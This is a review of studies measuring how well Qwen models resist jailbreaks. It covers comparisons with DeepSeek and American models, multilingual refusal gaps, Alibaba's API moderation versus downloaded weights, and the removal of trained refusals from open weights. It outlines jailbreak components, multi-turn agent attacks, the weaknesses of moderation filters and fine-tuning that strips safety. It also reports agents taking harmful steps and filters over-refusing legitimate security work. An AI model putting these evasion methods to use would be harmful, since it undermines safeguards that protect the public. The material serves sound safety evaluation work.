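| Tong and colleagues, February 2026 | Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Max | mixed against V3.2, better than Speciale | mostly worse than Claude; better than Gemini 2.5 Flash under jailbreaks |
| aiXamine, 2026 | Qwen3.5, 4B to 122B | better than R1 | level with Claude Haiku 4.5, better than GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash |
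| F5 Labs, May 2026 | Qwen3.5, eight sizes | – | 27B, 122B and 397B better than most closed models; 0.8B and 2B near zero |
| F5 Labs, July 2026 | Qwen3.5, four sizes | – | better than Grok 4.3, worse than a new Nvidia model |
| Adversarial Tales, 2026 | Qwen family | – | worse than Anthropic's models |
| Morality Dilemma, 2026 | Qwen3-235B | – | better than three leading models, worse than Llama-3.1-8B |

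The rows are not equally strong evidence. The 0DIN scorecards and Morality Dilemma are the weakest, and Protect AI did not use exactly the same attacks on Qwen and GPT-4.1.

### "Chinese models are less safe"

The best evidence for this claim is the gap CAISI found between DeepSeek and the American models, which is too large to blame on a lenient judge or an unlucky sample. FAR.AI's result for V4-Pro suggests that DeepSeek hadn't fixed the problem by May 2026. The claim also holds for Qwen when compared with Anthropic's Claude models, which did better in most of the tests that included both, sometimes by a wide margin. The main exception is aiXamine, where Qwen3.5 matched Claude Haiku 4.5 but refused far more harmless requests.

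However, that claim doesn't hold up well for Chinese models in general. The general-content test in ForesightSafety Bench covers ten Chinese and eight American models. Under attack, the Chinese models' ASRs averaged 10.9% and the American models' 9.4%. The medians were further apart, at 6.7% and 2.7%, so the typical American model was somewhat safer. But ASRs varied much more within each group, from 0.07% to 33% for the American models and from 0.73% to 45% for the Chinese ones. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, both Chinese, were among the six safest, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the three least safe.

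Knowing that a model is Chinese therefore reveals little about how well it resists jailbreaks. Its developer, its version and whether it has a filter are more informative. Many of the comparisons test open Chinese weights against American services, and that difference can matter a lot. By DeepSeek's own figures, its filter cut R1's unsafe rate under attack from 85.9% to 4.3%, lower than that of any American model in the same test.

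### "Qwen is safer than DeepSeek"

Eight of the tests in the table cover both Qwen and DeepSeek models. Qwen did better in five, if DeepSeek's filter is left out, and the other three had mixed results. DeepSeek did not beat Qwen on every measure in any of the eight. The strongest evidence is DeepSeek's own test, because the company ran the same jailbreaks on both models and had no motive to make Qwen look good.

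However, much of Qwen's lead over DeepSeek depends on R1, which did badly in nearly every test that included it and was the only DeepSeek model in two of Qwen's five wins. DeepSeek's general-purpose models came closer to Qwen. In early 2025, Qwen2.5 beat V3 or its March update in three tests, by about 4 to 30 points depending on the test and category. Results against the later V3.1 and V3.2 were mixed. Qwen3-32B was worse than V3.1 in long conversations, and Qwen3-235B was worse than V3.2 on environmental harm but better on science.

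None of these tests compares the two companies' latest models. aiXamine ran standard attacks on every model, and Qwen3.5 resisted more than 98% of them. FAR.AI's researchers developed or chose attacks specifically to break DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave in to at least 98% of them. Qwen3.5 might also have failed against attacks tailored to it, so these results don't show which model is safer. The evidence supports saying that Qwen2.5 was safer than R1 as a download. Qwen may well still be ahead with the current models, but confirming that would require running the same attacks on both.

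## Does Qwen refuse less reliably in some languages?

Most of the tests have used prompts in English or Chinese. In other languages, the results depend heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, refused only about a quarter of harmful requests in Yoruba, a West African language, although many of its other answers may have been nonsense. In an October 2026 test of Qwen3.5-27B in 60 languages, about one request in 250 succeeded.

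### Why refusals may not carry over

Most safety training examples are in English, and Alibaba's probably include a good deal of Chinese. The model has to apply what it learned to languages with few or no examples. This is hardest in low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Somali, which have little text available for training.

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful, and that has to lead to a refusal. Researchers can study both steps by looking at the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that these numbers differ clearly between harmful and harmless prompts in English but often overlap in other languages, which weakens the signal to refuse.

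In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only these internal numbers from Qwen2.5-7B and two other small models. For languages such as Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers worked well, so the information was present even where the models often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, classifiers using the models' later layers did little better than guessing, so the first step had failed too.

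### Qwen2.5-7B in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages. They translated the models' answers back into English and used WildGuard, a model trained for this kind of grading, to classify whether each answer complied. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with, so lower is safer.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 2-9B |
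|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| English | 9.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Italian | 9.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Russian | 9.6% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| French | 12.4% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Polish | 12.4% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| German | 13.5% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 14.9% | 11.9% | 3.1% |
| Dutch | 16.1% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Arabic | 16.3% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Thai | 21.0% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 22.2% | 25.0% | 5.4% |
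| Korean | 23.4% | 29.2% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 74.0% | 82.9% | 56.6% |

The study's text gives Qwen's Yoruba rate as 74.9%, but no whole number of answers out of 572 rounds to that. The table's figure of 74.0% is probably correct, since it corresponds to 423 answers.

All three models did far worse in Yoruba than in any other language, but Qwen complied more often than Gemma in every language and more often than Llama in 11 of the 14. Qwen complied with about 85 requests in Chinese and 55 in English, a difference too large to be due to chance. Alibaba presumably trained Qwen on a lot of Chinese text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain the difference.

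Ifebi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, using 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. Plain translations succeeded 96% of the time in Swahili, 90% in Scottish Gaelic and 75% in Yoruba. The Yoruba rate nearly matches the earlier study's, but this is weak confirmation because both teams drew requests from AdvBench, translated them with Google Translate and used WildGuard as the judge. The benchmark has no results for Qwen3 or Qwen3.5.

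### When the answer makes no sense

A model that writes a language badly may respond to a harmful request with text that neither refuses nor helps. Such responses make the model look safe if the judge counts them as failed attacks, but dangerous if the judge counts everything except a refusal as a successful attack.

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, measured the size of this problem for Qwen2.5-7B. He asked the model 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali, and sorted the answers into three groups instead of two:

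| Language | Refused | Complied | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Somali | 25 | 4 | 71 |

The unclear answers were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. The attack success rate (ASR) in Somali is 4% if only compliant answers count as successes, 14% if the unclear answers are left out (4 of the 29 clear answers), and 75% if anything but a refusal counts.

Dahir then gave the model 50 harmless requests in Somali. It wrote mainly in Somali 88% of the time, but none of its answers was on topic or helpful. The model's failure to refuse is therefore weak evidence about its safety training, since it couldn't do ordinary tasks in Somali either. One person translated the requests and checked the grading, but the pattern is strong enough that a few mistakes would not change it.

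This problem could affect the high rates in Minionese, because Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that WildGuard did not classify as a refusal. They removed incoherent answers first, but their automatic checks covered only language, characters and length, so most of Qwen's useless Somali answers would have passed. The 96% for Swahili is best read as the share of requests that Qwen didn't refuse. Wang and colleagues' 74% for Yoruba may be inflated in the same way, because they had no separate category for nonsense.

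Better language skills can also make a model's remaining failures to refuse more serious. Gemma-2-9B, the strongest in Somali of the four models Dahir tested, refused 60 of the harmful requests and complied with 10, and nine of those answers were coherent passages in Somali. Qwen complied with four, and none of its answers was a coherent passage in Somali.

Poor translation of the prompts can also affect the results. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, but not Qwen. Jailbreak attempts using machine-translated conversations had average success rates of 45.7% in isiXhosa and 49.1% in isiZulu, compared with 72.7% in English. The models also gave more irrelevant and nonsensical answers in those two languages, so Marx and Dunaiski attributed the lower success rates to the translations rather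 than to stronger safeguards.

To check, they had native speakers correct the opening prompts and carry on the conversations themselves. The rates rose to 58.0% in isiXhosa and 61.7% in isiZulu. Human attackers also raised the English rate by slightly more, to 88.1%, so these increases support their explanation less than they seem to. Much of the increase probably came from a person adapting to the model's replies.

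Government AI safety institutes and other public bodies ran into the same difficulty in a joint test led by Singapore. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The test did not include Qwen. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and nonsense answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Human graders accepted an answer only if it was both safe and relevant, so gibberish could not earn a good score. In several languages, including Mandarin, some answers began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions.

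### Qwen-Max in English and Chinese

Qwen handles both English and Chinese well, so garbled answers are much less likely to distort a comparison between them. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-Max and three other models in both languages through their developers' APIs.

The researchers tested 32 harmful questions, which their summary describes as 32 types of jailbreak. They asked each question in six ways: plainly, with a full four-part jailbreak, and with four versions that each left out one part. The parts were a role-play setting, harmless questions around the harmful one, a request for arguments on both sides, and a prescribed opening for the answer. They sent every version 25 times in each language to each model, for a total of 38,400 answers (32 × 6 × 25 × 2 × 4). Two bilingual researchers graded each answer and counted it as a success only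 if it contained concrete unsafe content.

| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Chinese | Full jailbreak, English | Full jailbreak, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 0% | 1.25% | 79.69% | 89.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.75% | 15.25% | 69.13% | 84.75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.69% | 15.28% | 79.06% | 76.63% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 6.63% | 32.19% | 38.50% |

Qwen-Max was the best of the four models at refusing plain requests in Chinese and tied for best in English, but it was the worst in both languages under the full jailbreak. The jailbreak's success against Qwen-Max depended heavily on its request for arguments on both sides. Without that request, the attack success rate fell to about 29% in either language.

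Under the full jailbreak, Qwen-Max's attack success rate (ASR) was almost 10 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English. But the test had only 32 different questions, each repeated 25 times, and 10 points is equivalent to about three of them. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal activities, where the ASR was 92.4% in Chinese and 69.2% in English. On questions about abuse of online services, Qwen-Max did worse in English.

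The English totals may also contain errors. The number of questions in each topic can be worked out from the published percentages, and the topic results add up exactly to the published totals in Chinese but not in English. The English rates recalculated from the topic results are about 81% for Qwen-Max, 55% for both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, and 31% for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues wrote that every model did worse in Chinese, which is consistent with the recalculated rates but not with Gemini's published English total. Qwen-Max ranks last and does worse in Chinese on either set of figures.

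This gap may exist simply because Alibaba's safety training covered English better. The results for Qwen2.5-7B also suggest this. Huang and colleagues suggested that safety training misses many of the euphemisms and coded expressions Chinese internet users have. That may be true, but slang is unlikely to explain this gap because the researchers translated their questions directly from English and checked that the meaning matched.

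*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found a smaller difference between English and Spanish. Attacks on Qwen Omni, an Alibaba model that handles other media as well as text, succeeded 31.2% of the time in US English and 35.6% in Mexican Spanish. How it compared with other models changed more. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about 2.8 times as high against Qwen Omni as against GPT-5 in English, and 8 times as high in Spanish. Mistral's Pixtral Large was easier to attack than Qwen Omni in English but slightly harder in Spanish. A ranking based only on English prompts may therefore not hold in another language.

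### Agents in Hindi and Telugu

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine or an email account, as well as write text. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks over the course of a conversation. It used 44 tasks, each worded in four ways.

For every prompt, Gemini 3 Pro wrote up to ten plans in English. Each plan gave the attacker a harmless-looking identity and split the task into steps. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B then played the attacker in one of seven languages, with up to ten turns per plan, and also judged the replies. An attack succeeded only when the agent completed every step of a plan. Qwen3-Next was also one of the five targets, and in English it was the most compliant. It scored 72.7 out of 100 for how much of the harmful task it carried out, compared with 61.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 32.3 for Claude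 Sonnet 4.5.

To compare languages, Talokar and colleagues calculated hazard ratios, a measure from medical statistics. The hazard here is the chance that the next plan works, given that all the earlier ones failed:

hazard ratio = hazard in another language ÷ hazard in English

If the next plan has a 40% chance of jailbreaking the model in English, a hazard ratio of 0.6 means it has a 24% chance in the other language. A ratio above 1 means the model is easier to jailbreak in that language than in English. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 shows no clear difference.

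| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.73 to 1.38 | 0.84 to 1.29 |
| French | 0.95 to 1.44 | 0.84 to 1.53 | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73 to 1.16 | 0.83 to 1.65 | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.95 | 0.94 to 1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80 to 1.35 | 0.79 to 1.47 | 1.18 to 2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 | 0.87 to 1.69 | 0.72 to 1.37 |

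Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu than in English. About one of the 18 comparisons would look significant by chance, and the Hindi result is only just significant. The Telugu result is much stronger.

It probably doesn't mean that Qwen3-Next refuses more in Telugu. Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and found that the model often took harmful steps but used its tools too imperfectly to achieve the attacker's goal. The score for harmful work counts such steps, and on that score Telugu was among Qwen3-Next's two worst languages. An agent has to get a whole series of actions right, while a chatbot only has to write a harmful answer, so an agent's weak language skills can make an attack fail even when it doesn't refuse.

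Qwen3-Next's scores on harmless versions of the tasks complicate this explanation. It scored 76.2 in Telugu, 79.1 in Hindi and 79.2 in English, so it was nearly as capable in Telugu as in the other two languages. But each of those tasks came in a single prompt, and the model may make more mistakes over a long conversation. The attacker could also be part of the cause, since Qwen3-Next may write less convincing messages in Telugu than in English.

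OpenAI's moderation filter cut Qwen3-Next's harmful-work score by 12.5% in English but only 2.4% in Telugu. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt worked about as well in both languages, cutting the score by 38.9% in English and 36.7% in Telugu.

### Qwen3.5 in 60 languages

The newest and largest test found almost no language gap in Qwen3.5-27B. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, created many variants of 200 harmful English requests by changing the wording and details, then produced them in 60 languages, for a total of about 174,000 prompts per model. An OpenAI safety model judged whether the answers were harmful. The last column of the table gives the share of similar but harmless requests that each model refused.

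| Model | Original English | Average, 60 languages | Chinese | Yoruba | Zulu | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0% | 13.7% | 3.0% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 4.6% |

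Testing a model only in English can be misleading. Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, refused all 200 original English requests but failed on almost one in seven across the 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B did about equally well on both.

Qwen3.5 didn't achieve this by refusing whatever it found hard to understand, since it refused 2.0% of the harmless requests in Yoruba, fewer than in English (4.3%) or Chinese (8.8%). Those rates may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. When Neuwinger and colleagues put requests inside ten common jailbreaks, fewer than 0.1% of the harmful requests succeeded, but the model also refused 31.1% of the harmless requests.

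Nonsensical answers could still make Qwen look safer than it is in languages with little training text. The judge checked for harmful answers and refusals, so an irrelevant answer in Zulu would count as neither. The judge could evidently detect harmful answers in Yoruba, since it found them for 16% of Llama's prompts, but that doesn't show how good Qwen's Yoruba is. This is much less of a concern for Chinese, French and other languages with plenty of training text.

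Qwen3.5 gave harmful answers in 0.4% of attempts on average, but each of the 200 requests had roughly 870 variants, and 42.5% of the requests got a harmful answer to at least one variant. If all the requests had been equally likely to get a harmful answer, about 97% of them would have gotten at least one. The harmful answers were therefore concentrated in certain requests, and misuse of computer code had the highest rate, at 1.2%.

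The drop from 74% in Yoruba for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.7% for Qwen3.5-27B is too large to come from different prompts alone. But the newer model is almost four times the size, and the judge in its test counted only unsafe answers as failures, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects better safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues' main comparison includes no smaller Qwen3.5 model, and the 0.8B and 2B versions did badly on F5 Labs' index of common attacks. All the prompts were single messages, so Qwen3.5's low rates may not hold in longer conversations, where Qwen3-32B did badly.

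## Is Qwen safer through Alibaba's API than as downloaded weights?

Alibaba's hosted API is probably safer than a downloaded copy of the same model, because it screens prompts and answers with a moderation layer that the copy lacks. We don't know how much safer, because no published study appears to have sent the same harmful requests to both a downloaded Qwen model and Alibaba's API. The indirect evidence is mixed, since Alibaba's services have blocked political questions that a local copy answered, but many jailbreaks have succeeded through the API.

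### A request on Alibaba's servers

The moderation layer first screens the incoming text. According to Qwen Cloud, one of Alibaba's platforms for hosted models, this covers the system prompt and the earlier conversation as well as the newest message. If the text passes, the model writes an answer, which may be a refusal, and the layer screens that too. The screening happens on every call, and developers don't have to turn it on.

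If the API's filter blocks the prompt or the answer, the developer's software receives a status 400 error. The error message usually shows which one was blocked, but one version reads only "Input or output data may contain inappropriate content." When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Testers who save the errors can therefore tell most filter blocks from model refusals, but an attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't show whether the filter or the model stopped an attack.

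The layer screens the conversation history, so it could in principle detect a harmful request that an attacker spreads over several messages. Qwen3-32B performed badly against such attacks in Cisco's tests. Qwen Cloud gives no figures for how well the screening works and describes the blocked content only as harmful, illegal or inappropriate.

The platform also detects abuse and limits how fast a customer can send requests, which could slow an automated attack that needs thousands of attempts. It leaves some protections to developers, such as checking answers before showing them to users and writing system prompts that resist prompt injection.

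### The stricter check

Alibaba Cloud sells a second check, called Guardrails, to customers of its Model Studio platform. A developer has to activate the service, authorise it in the console and add a header (a line of settings) to each request. Alibaba charges for at least 1,000 tokens per check, so an operator that handles many short messages has a financial reason to leave it off.

The service applies a standard filter to most Qwen models and a stronger one to Qwen-Max models, sometimes using an additional language model to improve the stronger filter's accuracy. Both filters check for pornography, politics, violence and harmful prompts. The text filters that Alibaba recommends are based on Qwen3Guard.

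Guardrails has labels for weapons and drugs, but also for political figures, individual religions and advertisements for part-time jobs. Customers can switch off most labels, though not certain "red-line" ones, so two companies using the same Qwen model can have different filters.

Alibaba's example asks Qwen-Plus for a plan to rob a bank. The resulting error flags the output, which suggests that the prompt passed the first check and the second one blocked the answer. The example doesn't include the blocked answer, which may have been a real plan or just a refusal that mentioned robbery. The automatic layer and Guardrails use the same error code, so a tester has to record whether Guardrails was on.

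It is unclear whether the Chinese and international services filter differently. Alibaba Cloud's *输入输出内容审核*, a Chinese-language guide to input and output moderation, also presents the extra service as optional. It describes the models' "own" compliance checks as usually effective, but doesn't specify whether these are the automatic filter, the trained refusals or both. The examples in both guides use Alibaba's server address in China. Customers select a region before they adjust the Guardrails labels, but neither guide lists different rules for different regions.

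Chinese law gives Alibaba a reason to be stricter about politics in China. The news digest *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) explains that rules in force since August 2023 forbid generative AI services from producing content that incites subversion of state power. Those rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. It would take testing to find out whether Alibaba also treats requests about malware or weapons differently by region.

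### What a downloaded copy lacks

None of the protections on Alibaba's servers come with a downloaded copy, and other companies that host open Qwen models make their own choices.

| Protection | Alibaba's API | Downloaded weights | Another company's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | yes | yes, unless someone has modified the weights | yes, unless the host has modified the weights |
| Screening of prompts and answers | on every call | only if the user adds it | depends on the host |
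| Stricter screening | if the developer turns it on | only if the user adds it | depends on the host |
| Abuse detection and rate limits | yes | no | depends on the host |

A company that runs the downloaded weights can add Qwen3Guard and get some of the same protection, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave it out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about open models generally, noting that companies with closed models can control and monitor use more closely.

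A filter may add less protection than you would expect from its overall detection rate, because it tends to catch requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests and Google's Gemma-4-31B. When the requests were worded indirectly, Gemma answered 340 of them at least once in eight tries. Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of all the requests but only 26% of those 340, or about 88. The main results also held for Qwen3-32B. Karne screened only prompts, and Alibaba's service might catch some of the rest when it screens the answers.

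Filters also block legitimate work. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the site's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial APIs, but the services refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the team completed the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A security team running a downloaded Qwen model would also avoid outside filters, although the model itself might still refuse.

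### Political questions, local and hosted

The most direct comparison of a local and a hosted Qwen model comes from a study of political censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts about China that DeepSeek-R1 censored. They gave the same prompts to a local copy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, which clearly refused only 13. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's chat website, but they reported no rate there.

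The difference suggests that Alibaba restricts answers in the service as well as in the model. But a chat website can have its own instructions and filters, so the API may not restrict answers in the same way. The local model may also have censored more than its low number of refusals suggests. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that refusals of political questions in one family of models fell from 25% to zero over three generations while slanted answers increased.

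Naseh and colleagues wanted to isolate political censorship, so they removed any prompt that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe or harmful. The remaining prompts contained no harmful requests of the kind used in jailbreak tests, so their result can't show whether Alibaba's website would have blocked a malware request that the local model answered.

Newer open Qwen models may also have stronger political censorship in their weights. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI gave Qwen3.8-27B a set of 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and a language model judged 98 of the answers to be censored, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*. Interpretic had an interest in a high number because it was releasing an uncensored version of the model. If the result is right, the difference in political censorship between downloaded and hosted Qwen may be much smaller now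 than it was for QwQ.

The evidence from Alibaba's API comes from Ju-Chun Ko, a Taiwanese member of parliament. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status, in Chinese and in English. Qwen3-Max returned error 400 on several, including whether Taiwan is a country and when its National Day is. Ko attributed the errors to filtering on the server.

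That is a reasonable reading, since Alibaba's moderation layer uses the same status code. But code 400 can also mean a technical fault, and Ko did not report the accompanying messages. The requests also went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that may apply its own filter. Alibaba has not released Qwen3-Max's weights, so nobody outside the company can check how the model would have answered without a filter.

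*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the APIs of OpenAI and DeepSeek also return error 400 for content they block. For Qwen, the political evidence makes it likely that a filter was operating, but a filter that blocks content about Taiwan may still allow requests for phishing emails.

### Jailbreaks that got through the API

Two earlier studies give a better idea of how the hosted service handles harmful requests, although neither compared it with a local copy. Just under 35% of Protect AI's attacks on Qwen2.5-Max succeeded, and Huang and colleagues' full jailbreak of Qwen-Max worked about 80% of the time in English and 89% in Chinese.

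These figures put an upper limit on how much the filter can have contributed. An attack that succeeded can't have been blocked, so:

share of attacks blocked ≤ 1 − ASR

In Huang and colleagues' test, the filter blocked at most about 20% of the jailbreak attempts in English and 11% in Chinese, if the researchers counted blocked attempts as failures. The true shares may have been lower, because the model presumably refused some attempts itself. The filter evidently did little to stop this jailbreak, even in Chinese, the language Alibaba has the most reason to screen carefully.

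DeepSeek's filter appears to have been much stricter, since it stopped nearly all of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own test. Alibaba may have strengthened its screening since the tests of Qwen-Max, and customers who turn on Guardrails should get more protection than the default, but there are no published figures for either.

### Qwen on other companies' servers

People can also use Qwen through other companies that host open models. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied such companies in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, using data from the last three months of 2025. The data came from AI Ping, a service that routes requests among 29 providers, and some of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping.

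They found that providers offering a model under the same name differed in speed, how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. They also warned that a host may alter the model or its prompts, or add safety layers. They did not measure safety or check that every host was running the original weights, so their results do not show that any host made Qwen more or less safe.

Cost gives users a reason to leave Alibaba's API. Li and colleagues calculated that, for about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, choosing among providers cost 37.8% less than official pricing. Customers who switch lose Alibaba's moderation layer, and the new host may not have its own.

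Inconsistent errors can also distort a safety test. Some hosts returned an empty reply with a success code. If a tester's software treats that reply as an answer, a judge will probably mark it safe because it contains nothing harmful, and the model will appear to have resisted an attack it may never have received.

### What CAISI's comparison measured

The choice between weights and API can affect a comparison between countries. In the safety tests for its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran Chinese weights without filters on its own cloud servers and compared them with American models behind their providers' safeguards.

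| | Without added filters | With the provider's filters |
|---|---|---|
| American models | no safety results | tested |
| Chinese models | tested | not tested |

The difference between the two tested groups comes from both the models and the American filters. As an invented example, suppose a Chinese model answers 30% of harmful requests without a filter and an American model answers 5% with one. If the American model would have answered 20% without its filter, then 10 of the 25 percentage points come from the models and 15 from the filter.

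CAISI could have separated the two effects, at least partly. It ran its capability tests on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. Running the harmful requests on those versions too would have filled one of the empty cells in the table.

Filters on American models can have a very large effect on test results. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, a provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, while Qwen3.8-27B answered all 600. The blocks made Claude look incapable because the puzzles tested reasoning, but in a jailbreak test they would have made it look almost perfectly safe. *RefusalBench* (2026) cautions that Anthropic's high refusal rate on biology prompts reflects its whole service, including any filters, and not the weights alone.

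Testing open weights without a filter is fair for estimating what a malicious user could get from each model, because that user would choose the unfiltered copy. CAISI called its results a lower bound for open models, since people can also remove the trained refusals. But a company choosing between two hosted services needs to know how both perform with their filters on. CAISI did not query the Chinese companies' APIs and warned that testing them might give different results, especially on safety.

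The same reasoning applies to Qwen. In aiXamine, only Claude Haiku 4.5 had its provider's filter, which makes Qwen3.5's similar score more impressive.

### The missing test

Ko called for systematic comparisons of how API and local versions of the same models answer political questions. A similar comparison for harmful requests would need an open checkpoint that Alibaba also hosts, such as one of the Qwen3.5 models. Testers would run it locally without a filter, through the API in China, through the API in another region, and through the API with Guardrails on. They would keep the system prompt, thinking mode and other settings the same.

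Testers would also have to check that the API was serving the same weights as the download. One method is to send both versions many harmless prompts and test statistically whether the answers could come from the same model. Without this check, a difference in harmful answers might come from a compressed or updated model rather than the filter.

The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The harmless ones would show how much the filter hinders ordinary users, which may be very little. Spörer (2026) found in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* that filters in Chinese models refused legitimate finance questions in only 0.08% of attempts. The refusals depended on the access route as much as on the model.

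Each prompt would need to be sent several times. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), the filter of Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, let a request through twice and then blocked it ten times in a row. The researchers eventually counted a request as blocked after a single block, but as allowed only after three passes in a row. That rule suited their search for the text that triggered the filter. A safety test should instead report how often each prompt gets through, since an attacker can also try again.

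Testers should record how each attempt ended, not just whether it succeeded. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorted refusals of questions about political figures into errors, prewritten messages and refusals the model generated. Qwen was one of three models that generated their own refusals much more often than the others. A jailbreak test could use the same categories and add one for technical faults, which shouldn't count as safe answers.

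The local copy would show what the API's filter had hidden. If the API blocks a request and the local model refuses it too, the filter probably added nothing. If the local model usually gives a harmful answer, the filter probably prevented one. The useful cases are therefore the requests on which the two versions differ, and McNemar's test, which Ko used to compare languages, is designed for such pairs:

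χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of requests that get a harmful answer only from the local copy, and c is the number that get one only through the API. Suppose that out of 500 requests, b is 40 and c is 10. The result is (40 − 10)² ÷ (40 + 10), or 18, far above 3.84, which chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. Alibaba's service would then have reduced harmful answers by 30 in 500, or six percentage points.

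## How easily are refusals removed from open Qwen models?

Refusals are easy to remove from an open Qwen model. A downloaded copy has no filter, only the refusals Alibaba trained into it, and people with the weights can train or edit those away. In a 2026 study, all eight Qwen3 models that researchers modified answered most harmful requests. In August, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that refused almost nothing was online a day after Alibaba released the original.

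### Why Alibaba can't protect or recall the weights

Safety training changes a model's parameters, and anyone with the model's files can change the parameters again. Refusing is one of many behaviors the model has learned, so a modification can weaken it while leaving most other abilities intact.

Developers can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that further training made models more willing to give harmful answers, even when the training text was harmless. A company that trains Qwen on its own documents may therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

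A provider that customises models on its own servers can screen the training data and test the result. Alibaba can't do this for a downloaded model, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. If Alibaba later finds a weakness, it can replace a hosted model for everyone. It can also publish a corrected download, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the research firm 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 such models and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies per model. Deleting one of these models does not delete the copies in other people's accounts.

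Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so removing a few accounts could have a larger effect than removing individual originals. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs wrote that the account's 936 models still exist as further copies elsewhere, but did not report how many.

### The Waterloo and FAR.AI study

University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (25 August 2026) reported that the university's researchers and FAR.AI had defeated the safeguards of 21 of the most popular open models. The 21 are less varied than that description suggests, with eight Qwen3 models, six Llama 3 models, two Mistral models, and five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had tried to make resistant to tampering. None has more than 8 billion parameters.

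Hossain and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in four sizes, from 0.6B to 8B parameters. They tested each size as both a base model, trained only to predict text, and a finished assistant, which has had further training.

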